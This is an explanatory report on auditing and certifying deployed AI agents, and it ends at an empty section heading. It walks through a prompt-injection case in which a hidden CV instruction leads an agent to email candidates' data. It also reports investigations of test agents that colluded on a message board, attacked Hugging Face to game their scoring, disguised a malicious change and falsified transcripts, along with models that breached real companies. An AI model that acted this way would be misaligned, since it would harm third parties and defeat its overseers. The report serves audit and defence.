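An agent can be unsafe even if its parts haven't changed since they were assessed. For example, a recruitment firm buys a guardrail, a model and an agent platform. One laboratory has shown that the guardrail blocks injections in the text it receives, another that the model refuses harmful requests, and a third that the platform calls only approved tools. The firm connects the guardrail to its chat window and lets the agent read CVs, look up candidates and send email.

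A CV arrives with a hidden instruction to email the other candidates' details to a "verification service". The guardrail never receives the CV, because the firm connected the guardrail only to the chat window. The model treats the instruction as an ordinary office task, and the platform sends the email because email is an approved tool. The three laboratories that tested the guardrail, the model and the platform were each right about their own product, but none tested the path from the CV to the email.

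An agent's permissions to read candidates' details, open documents from strangers and send email are dangerous only in combination. The agent couldn't send the details without email, and it would be much harder to hijack if it didn't open strangers' documents. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so a reviewer who approves tools one at a time will miss most of what needs checking.

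Chains of agents add another weakness. If one agent summarises invoices and a second pays them, the second may receive the summary as a trusted internal message. An attacker who gets an instruction into the summary then bypasses any filter on outside text. AIUC-1 lists protection against subordinate agents silently inheriting higher permissions from the agents that direct them, but only as a "may" control under A003.

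Combining two defences can also achieve less than a buyer expects. If a guardrail and a model each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If both are built on the same underlying model and miss the same attacks, 5% get past both. A buyer couldn't tell which is the case from separate test reports on the two products.

The customer's prompt can also change how the system behaves. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, two tasks required nearly the same checks on experimental data. Agents preparing a journal submission committed serious violations in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents preparing a grant renewal. It's hard to know from two tasks what caused the difference, but a customer who rewrites an agent's role can't assume the supplier's test results still apply.

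### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies have long split security duties with their customers, and the same approach is spreading to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing model providers cover matters such as training data and secure development. According to its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), customers are responsible for designing and enforcing controls within their own organisations.

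In the recruitment example, the supplier could reasonably say that the customer should have sent CVs through the guardrail, and the customer could reasonably say that the supplier should have done this by default. A written division of duties would have exposed the disagreement before the attack. AIUC-1 lists this only as a "may" control under the optional requirement E017, so a certified supplier may not have one.

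HubSpot and its customers share the duties for Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes how a customer fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither side fully controls or sees.

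### What suppliers disclose

Customers can do their share only if suppliers tell them enough. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found agent-specific safety documents, known as system cards, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of their case studies gives the number as only two. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents. They found documented third-party testing for three agents and no information about such testing for 23.

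Compliance documents were much more common. All but five of the agents had a documented compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, so a buyer is far more likely to find a certificate for the company than an evaluation of the agent. Staufer says in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath".

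The Index measures disclosure, so an agent with no published results may still have passed thorough private tests. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30. The Index also leaves out specialised agents, and some suppliers have probably published more since December.

### Standard configurations, signed lists and change notices

The simplest way for suppliers to narrow these gaps is to certify a standard configuration and sell it with the important settings locked. A customer that accepts it runs something close to what the assessor tested. But businesses buy agents to work with their own data and systems, and each connection takes the agent further from the certified configuration. The supplier could certify several configurations, though it can't anticipate every combination of tools.

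A supplier can also publish a digitally signed list of the agent's components and their versions, which lets customers detect tampering. AIUC-1 includes signed components (E004) and "agent cards" that declare an agent's tools and permissions (A003) as "may" controls. A valid signature shows that a component is the one the supplier approved, not that it's secure. With a hosted model, the customer has no file to check and has to trust the provider that the model behind the name hasn't changed.

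Change notices would help with hosted models, and AIUC wants providers to issue them more consistently. But a customer told only that a provider has "improved safety behaviour" still has to find out whether the agent has become easier to hijack. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies using hosted models set up compatibility gates, which are automatic tests that block an update if it falls below chosen safety and performance standards. A gate works only if the company can keep using the old version, which the provider may not allow.

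The supplier's signed component lists and notices also don't cover changes the customer makes. If an administrator gives the agent access to the payroll folder, every component still matches the supplier's list, and the supplier has no reason to send a notice.

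## How an audit of a deployed AI system works

An auditor who examines the customer's installation can find the payroll folder, because the audit starts from what the agent can currently access. For example, a hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and schedule payments. A finance manager must approve any payment above $5,000. The agent has been running for a year, and the board wants to know whether to keep it.

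### Fixing the question and recording the configuration

Each audit question should name a control and a period, such as "Between 1 January and 30 June, did a manager approve every payment above $5,000 before it was sent?" "Is the agent safe?" is too vague to answer. The wholesaler and the auditor should agree on the questions in writing before anyone opens the records, so that nobody can drop a question because the answer looks embarrassing. The period should include times when the control is under strain, such as the end of a quarter or the manager's holiday. If only 15 payments exceeded $5,000 in six months, the auditor might extend the period to a year.

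The auditor then records the model and version in use, the system prompt, tools, data sources, permissions, guardrail settings, approval rules, and who can change any of these. This information should come from the live system, because the documentation may describe the intended setup rather than the actual one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, warns against treating a test copy as a stand-in for the deployed system without checking that the two match.

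The history of changes matters as much as the current settings. If the wholesaler switched models on 1 April, the six months of records come from two systems, and a clean record from January to March is weak evidence about the current one.

### Comparing permissions with needs

The auditor lists everything the agent is able to do and compares it with what the agent has done and what its job requires. For the wholesaler, part of the list might look like this:

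| Permission | Use in six months | Needed? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice inbox | Daily | Yes | Keep |
| Schedule payments | Daily | Yes | Keep, with the approval rule |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Twice | No, staff do this | Remove, and investigate both changes |
| Read the payroll folder | Never | No | Remove |
| Read last year's orders | Never | Yes, for the annual reconciliation | Keep, but only during that month |

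The last row shows why the auditor can't simply remove every unused permission. Someone who knows the business has to explain what the agent needs, and that person may ask for more permissions than it needs, to avoid trouble later. There is also no agreed method for making the comparison. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Participants ranked developing permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all the priorities they considered.

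### Sampling the records of what the agent did

Some questions don't require a sample. A short program can compare every payment above $5,000 with the approval records and list those without an approval. Sampling is for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether an invoice matched the goods that arrived.

A random sample lets the auditor estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. A targeted sample, perhaps of the largest payments and those to new bank accounts, is better for finding problems but can't be used to estimate the error rate across all payments. An auditor who uses both should report the results separately.

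Auditors also need to check the records themselves. A payment that is on the bank statement but missing from the agent's log means the log is incomplete, and a payment that is only in the log means the log contains something that didn't happen.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as the chain of thought. The agent might write, "The manager has approved this invoice, so I can pay it." But the model may be mistaken, or an instruction in the invoice may have manipulated the model. The same fault that causes a bad payment can also produce a convincing explanation for it. The approval system's record of the manager's decision and the bank's record of the transfer come from outside the model. If they contradict the model's explanation, the auditor should rely on the records.

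The chain of thought is still useful for working out why something happened. If the agent wrote that an invoice had "updated payment instructions", the auditor knows which document to open next.

### Testing the controls and the off switch

Records only cover situations that arose. If no blocked supplier sent an invoice in six months, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the block works and has to submit a test invoice from a blocked supplier. The auditor might also submit an invoice for $5,001 and three for $4,900 from the same supplier on the same day, to find out whether the approval rule catches split bills. These tests show whether the control stopped the payment, whether an alert reached anyone and whether that person acted on it.

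The auditor can run the tests on the live system or on a copy. A copy is safer but may have fewer connections, less data or stricter settings, so the auditor should list the differences. If the approval rule is in the bank's software and the copy isn't connected to the bank, the auditor can't test the rule on the copy.

Staff also need to be able to stop the agent, and confirming that a stop button exists is not enough to show that they can. The best person to test is whoever would be on duty on a Sunday evening, not the engineer who installed the agent. The auditor asks this person to stop the agent, times how long it takes, and checks the records for anything that happened afterwards. For example, the auditor might find that the employee halted new payments in four minutes, but 11 payments already in the queue went out the next morning.

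### Incidents, findings and conditions

An incident review covers errors, complaints, reversed payments and security alerts from the audit period. For each one, the auditor asks how the wholesaler found out, how long that took, and whether the fix worked. An empty incident list may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking, so the auditor can compare the list with outside evidence, such as suppliers' complaints about missing money.

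The audit report should let the board judge how far to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports cover the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The report on a deployed system should also state conditions for continued use. For example, the auditor might conclude that the wholesaler can keep using the agent if it removes the payroll permission immediately and makes the stop button cancel queued payments within 30 days. The conclusion should lapse if the wholesaler changes the model or raises the $5,000 limit.

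### What each level of access allows

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the organisation lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send inputs and observe the responses | How the system responded to those inputs | Which controls were responsible, and what the system did for other users |
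| Logs and configuration | Read the settings, permissions and records of actions | Whether controls were on and worked during the period | Anything the logs omit |
| Model internals | Examine the model's weights and internal activity, or modify the model | What the model might do if its safeguards failed | Whether a customer configured the agent sensibly |
| Company records | Read incident reports, minutes and decisions, and interview staff | Whether people followed the procedures | How the agent behaves |

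"Black-box" access to a model is access through its public interface, and "white-box" access is full access. "Gray-box" access lies between them and may include the model's chain of thought or samples of internal logs.

More access isn't always more useful. The wholesaler's auditor needs logs, settings and company records to find out whether managers approved the payments. The model's weights wouldn't help with this, and the wholesaler couldn't provide them anyway if it rents the model from a developer.

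### Auditing the developer

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous third-party examination that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures its work against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". By "frontier" they mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the most capable. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a company with a well-protected public product can also have a riskier model that only employees use.

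They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, the chain of thought, some documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
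| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, and AAL-4 appeared infeasible. The cost figures are loose estimates, as the proposal states.

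Existing practice fell well short of this. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and examined a system once, under confidential contracts that varied between engagements. Few looked at how the company managed risk. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, and two work for AIUC, so they could benefit if developers adopted the idea. However, their account of current practice is more believable because it is unflattering to their own field.

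The proposal explicitly excludes companies that only deploy other developers' models, like the wholesaler. A developer's auditor can check how the company trains its models, protects the weights and decides on releases, but won't know that a wholesaler in another country gave its agent access to the payroll folder. The wholesaler's auditor will find that access but can't check how the developer trained the model.

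An auditor can confirm that the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 without a manager's approval, even if the auditor knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This is too strong for controls outside the model, like the payment limit. It's more plausible for a claim such as "the agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices", which depends on the model's behaviour in situations the auditor hasn't tried.

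The proposal's independence requirement is also stricter than AIUC's for deployment audits. Under the proposal, a company's internal audit department isn't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

Records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what happened. Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

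Their two main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the raw chain of thought. OpenAI says it intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing. But the records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this.

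Many of the agents had exercises they could not complete as intended and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The chain of thought was most valuable here because it showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, which a list of their actions could not have established.

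The agents' descriptions of their own actions were less reliable. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocuous label, which would have misled an investigator who read nothing else.

Some of the execution records were also false, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The wholesaler should keep its logs where the agent can't alter them, and its auditor should compare them with records the agent can't access, such as the bank's.

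METR also checked how complete its evidence was by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking in its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so METR believed it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Any auditor with two sets of records that should agree can use the same check.

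The report describes its own limits. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered as 26 June to 13 July, but agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer. Their scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune (2026), but METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims.

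The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read what it had done but couldn't find out whether it would have behaved differently with other instructions.

The investigators also had far too much to read, because most transcripts were very long, often millions of words or word fragments. They left much of the analysis to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any. The findings about motives would have been more convincing if the investigators had used a model from a different developer or read a larger sample themselves. The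 basic numbers depend less on the model's judgement, because METR could check them against the message board.

### What an audit can miss

An audit's findings concern a past period. If the wholesaler's auditor examines January to June and reports in August, and the board decides in September, the agent will have run unexamined for more than two months. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with annual or twice-yearly reviews of a company's management, extra reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring of settings. For the wholesaler, an automatic alert whenever someone changes the agent's permissions would probably be more useful than a second annual audit.

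Logs can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. A company might delete them after 30 days to save money, or record that the agent opened an invoice without keeping the text. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction, the auditor would see a strange payment but not its cause. Such gaps are best found before the audit period begins, when the company can still change what it records.

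A random sample of logs can easily miss rare failures. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six such cases, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison (2026). An auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have needed about 15,400 runs for an even chance. Searching all the logs for a known sign of failure works much better, but only for kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

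The results of different audits are also hard to compare. An auditor might test five controls at one company and find one failure, while another tests 40 at a second company and finds four. The second company could easily be the safer one. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, which suggests that the experts don't consider the existing ones adequate. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market.

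An auditor can examine only what the organisation provides. METR's investigation began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided the larger collection on the third visit, after METR had pointed out gaps. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

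METR took no payment, but it needs companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that the risk of losing future invitations affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. If such investigations became routine, a company would find it more awkward to refuse one.

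Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors make adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. If the wholesaler can't produce its approval records for March, the auditor shouldn't assume that March was like the other months. The missing records may belong to the agent's supplier, so a customer that wants to audit its agent should secure access to the logs in the contract.

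### When a test does real damage

Auditors can cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the models were working through a fictional scenario in test environments that should have had no route to the internet. The earliest cases dated from April. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident-register entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments.

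IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that one model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was genuine. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, so an empty incident list should not reassure an auditor much.

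Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. That may be true, but testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do without them, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use.

These were tests of models' hacking abilities. A test of the wholesaler's approval rule is much less risky, but it can still go wrong. If the rule fails, a fake invoice becomes a real payment, and an agent with a long-term memory might keep following the auditor's planted instruction after the test ends. The auditor can reduce the danger by using small amounts and a bank account that the wholesaler controls, warning the bank, and having someone who can stop the agent watch the test. If the test runs on a copy, the auditor should first confirm that the copy can't reach live systems. Some tests are too dangerous to run on a live system, and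 the auditor must then state in the report that the control remains untested there.

### Why the auditor still needs a standard

Suppose the auditor finds that 12 of the wholesaler's 300 payments above $5,000 went out without approval. To judge whether this is a serious failure, the auditor needs criteria for what the wholesaler ought to achieve. The payment records don't contain these criteria, which might come from the wholesaler's own policy, a contract, the law or a published standard.

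The wholesaler's own policy is the easiest standard to use, but a lax policy is easy to meet. A company that requires approval only above $1 million will pass almost any audit of its approval rule. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that if a developer claims only that it thought about safety before releasing a system, verifying the claim achieves little. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well, but find that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for frontier AI.

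An outside standard also covers controls the wholesaler never considered. If nobody there has thought about hidden instructions in invoices, its policy won't mention them, and an auditor who follows the policy won't check for them. An auditor working from AIUC-1 would at least ask about injection attempts, restrictions on tools and transaction caps. Two companies audited against the same list can also compare their results if their auditors did similar amounts of work.

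Some examinations do not need a published standard. METR investigated what the agents had done and why, and a list of controls would not have helped much with that. Even so, the message board counted as misconduct only because OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately.

In a routine audit, a published standard works best as a starting list to which the auditor adds the details of the installation. AIUC-1 requires transaction caps, so the auditor looks for one. The wholesaler still has to decide how large a payment an agent may make alone. The auditor can then judge whether the $5,000 cap fits that decision and whether the software enforced it.

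## How older security certifications have performed

Certificates for AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks. Certificates for chips, companies and websites are old enough for researchers to have compared some of them with what happened later. The results are mixed, and it's often hard to tell whether a certificate affected the outcome or whether certain kinds of products and companies were just more likely to get one.

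### A flaw in certified chips

In January 2017, researchers discovered that chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been producing weak cryptographic keys since at least 2012. The flaw, known as ROCA, was in a software library on the chips, which other companies built into identity cards, laptops and security tokens. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) reports that devices containing the library had been certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, and Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products. Some of the devices had reached level 5 of Common Criteria's seven assurance levels, with extra requirements.

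The library generated keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA device picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can forge the owner's signature, so the primes have to be unpredictable. Infineon's library chose only primes of the form

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a product of small primes and is the same for every key of a given length, so only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of randomness.

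An attacker who has only the public key needs at most about 141 processor-years to break a 2048-bit key from the library, which costs roughly $40,000 in rented computing. A thousand processors could do this in under two months. Svenda (2025) estimates in *Breaking the Estonian ID* that breaking a properly random key of the same length would take more than six quadrillion processor-years.

Nemec and colleagues estimate that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Nobody could count them exactly, because most devices' public keys aren't in any public directory. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the discoverers' disclosure page, reports about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys. Using Estonia's public lookup service for identity cards, the researchers found 71,417 vulnerable keys in a random sample of 130,152 citizens, or about 55%. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017, according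 to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

Evaluation laboratories keep their working papers confidential, so why they missed the flaw is partly guesswork. Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. Svenda adds that manufacturers keep as much of a chip's design secret as they can, partly because of certification requirements. This secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find the flaw.

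But the researchers who found the flaw never saw the code either. They generated large numbers of keys and noticed that the remainders after division by small primes were unevenly distributed. A laboratory could have done the same. Most likely, no evaluator ran this kind of test, because each key worked normally and each prime was in fact prime.

The certification rules may have encouraged designs of this type. FIPS 140-2 requires the numbers just above and below each prime to have a large factor, which gives designers a reason to construct primes instead of picking them at random. But Nemec and colleagues think Infineon's main motive was speed.

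*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* described a similar failure before ROCA. Researchers had recovered 184 secret keys from certified cards that Taiwan had issued to its citizens.

### Vulnerabilities across certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) used software to match 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%.

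The true share is probably higher, because the software can link a certificate to a vulnerability only if it finds the product in a catalogue of product names, and it found only 684. More than half of these had a known vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high for certified products in general, because products often enter the catalogue when someone reports a flaw in them. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, about one in nine catalogue matches was wrong.

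About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, and evaluators can't be expected to know about every future discovery. The other 41% may be more worrying, although some of those products may already have had patches when the evaluators examined them. The certification documents don't record which ones did.

Products certified at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not fewer. The rank correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, although Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong. Different kinds of product also tend to aim for different levels, which could explain some of the relationship with severity.

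The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification reduces vulnerabilities. Its software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the vulnerability analysis covers only Common Criteria.

Some cases show how a product can keep its certificate despite an obvious weakness. The evaluation of one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates, which record small changes to certified products. One supplier used an update to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several other suppliers argued that known vulnerabilities were outside the certificate's scope and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

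### Certified in September, breached in November

Target, one of the largest American retailers, was certified in September 2013 as meeting the payment card industry's security standard, according to Gregg Steinhafel, its chief executive at the time. That month, attackers compromised Fazio Mechanical Services, a Target contractor. The attackers entered Target's network on 15 November, according to *Breaking the Target* (2017).

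The attackers stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million customers. Target had reported costs of $61 million by April 2014, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014). Senate committee staff found that Target failed to respond to multiple automated warnings, IBTimes UK reports. An assessor who confirms in September that an alarm works cannot establish whether anyone will act on it in November.

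A defender of the standard can reply that Target must have stopped complying by the time of the attack. This is possible, because a company's network can change a lot in two months. The assessor may also have missed something in September. In either case, the standard could still be good.

This defence works for almost any breach, so accepting it means that breaches can almost never count as evidence against the standard. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements, and a typical company has a 99% chance of meeting each one on a given day. If lapses are independent, the company has about an 87% chance of breaking at least one requirement (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Investigators who search thoroughly after a breach will therefore usually find a lapse, whether or not it contributed to the attack.

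To test the standard fairly, investigators would have to look equally hard at similar companies that had not been breached. If 87% of those had lapses too, lapses would not explain the breaches. Recording each company's compliance throughout the year, before anyone knows which companies will be attacked, would be even better.

The defence is also little help to a bank or customer who relied on the certificate, because they could see only that Target had passed. If companies often stop complying within weeks, a yearly certificate is weak evidence of security even if the standard is excellent.

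### Who chooses to get certified

The most impressive figure in favour of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five basic technical controls, including software updates and limits on who can access accounts. Organisations can get the basic certificate through a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The NCSC reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without a certificate. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

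In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister presents the figure as proof that the scheme improves security. The figure shows a large difference between two groups, but certification is only one possible cause. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, and such a small group could easily be unusual in other ways.

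The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) suggests that organisations that get certified may already be more concerned about security than others. It surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. The certificate holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Part of this difference may be due to the scheme making them more aware of the danger. But they also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without certification. Pye Tait Consulting notes that they may be more predisposed to security, or overconfident about what they would have done.

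The way organisations got their insurance could widen the gap. Those given a free policy may forget they have it, while those that paid for cover will probably remember to claim. Some may also have bought cover because they knew they were at high risk.

It is hard to believe that these differences explain the whole 92%. If certified organisations claim 92% less often, uncertified ones claim 12.5 times as often. If certification did nothing and the only relevant difference were whether an organisation is careless, careless organisations would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones, and at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified as among the certified.

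Several moderate differences could together explain much more, because their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the uncertified organisations' habits would have led them to claim three times as often anyway, and that forgotten free policies double the gap. Together these account for a factor of six and leave a factor of about two. The scheme would then halve claims, which would still be a very good result for five basic controls.

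There is some direct evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet and that none were mitigated without them. The scheme therefore probably reduces claims, though by less than 92%. The government could measure the reduction by offering free certification to randomly chosen organisations and comparing their later claims with those of similar organisations that didn't get the offer.

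Careful organisations seem more likely to join Cyber Essentials, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is. Selection can also work the other way, with less careful organisations more likely to join. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. It examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

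| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the figures were about 0.17% and 0.38%, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Seals that are easy to get especially attract sites with something to hide. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and, like the auditors in Gujarat, was paid by those it assessed. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

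TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged sites by different criteria. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good practice. He discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

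He also checked whether TRUSTe's members did badly only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail more of the tests. Their disadvantage shrank but remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

Edelman thinks BBBOnLine did better because it examined applicants more closely. The evidence for this is weak. With only three untrustworthy sites out of 287, the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 3.0%, which includes the 2.5% rate for sites in general. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine is unfavourable, though this could be due to chance. Closer examination also led to a backlog of applicants, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new ones.

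### What carries over to AI agents

ROCA was a flaw in a software library that many certified products shared, much as many AI agents share a few underlying models. In June 2017, a memo warned EU governments about affected products by name. Estonia's cards used a certified chip that had the same faulty library but wasn't named in the memo, so the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September. Certificates for agents should therefore name the underlying model, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered weakness affects them.

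Outsiders can also look for weaknesses in an agent without seeing its code, as the ROCA researchers did with the chips, but their findings will be less certain. A free tool can detect the ROCA flaw in a key within a fraction of a second, and it gave no false alarms in a million tests. An agent, however, may ignore a hidden instruction 99 times and follow it the next time, so a tester can only estimate how often it fails.

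The success of basic controls against common attacks carries over only partly to AI agents. In ordinary software, a patch closes a known hole and stops the attack that used it. No patch reliably does this for prompt injection, because the agent has to read untrusted text to do its job. Limits on access carry over much better, because they apply regardless of what the agent reads.

Agents also change much faster than chips. A supplier can fix an agent in a day, while many of the Infineon chips had the faulty code in memory that nobody could rewrite. But researchers had years to examine the same Infineon library, and an agent may change before they can examine it as thoroughly. A study like that of Janovsky and colleagues would be difficult to repeat for agents, because it depends on matching reported flaws with named versions, and hosted models can change without a new version number.

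Frequent changes will make it even easier to blame a lapse after a breach, because the supplier of a certified agent will nearly always be able to point to something that changed after the assessment. A dated record of the agent's configuration would let investigators restore the old settings and repeat the attack. If the attack still worked, the change would be a poor explanation for the breach.

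Selection effects will matter at least as much for agents, and they could make certification look more or less effective than it is, since suppliers of risky agents may seek certification to reassure customers. An insurer comparing claims on certified and uncertified agents should therefore match agents that do the same job with similar permissions. It should also compare each agent's losses before and after certification, and include agents that applied and failed.

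## What the law makes of certificates and audits

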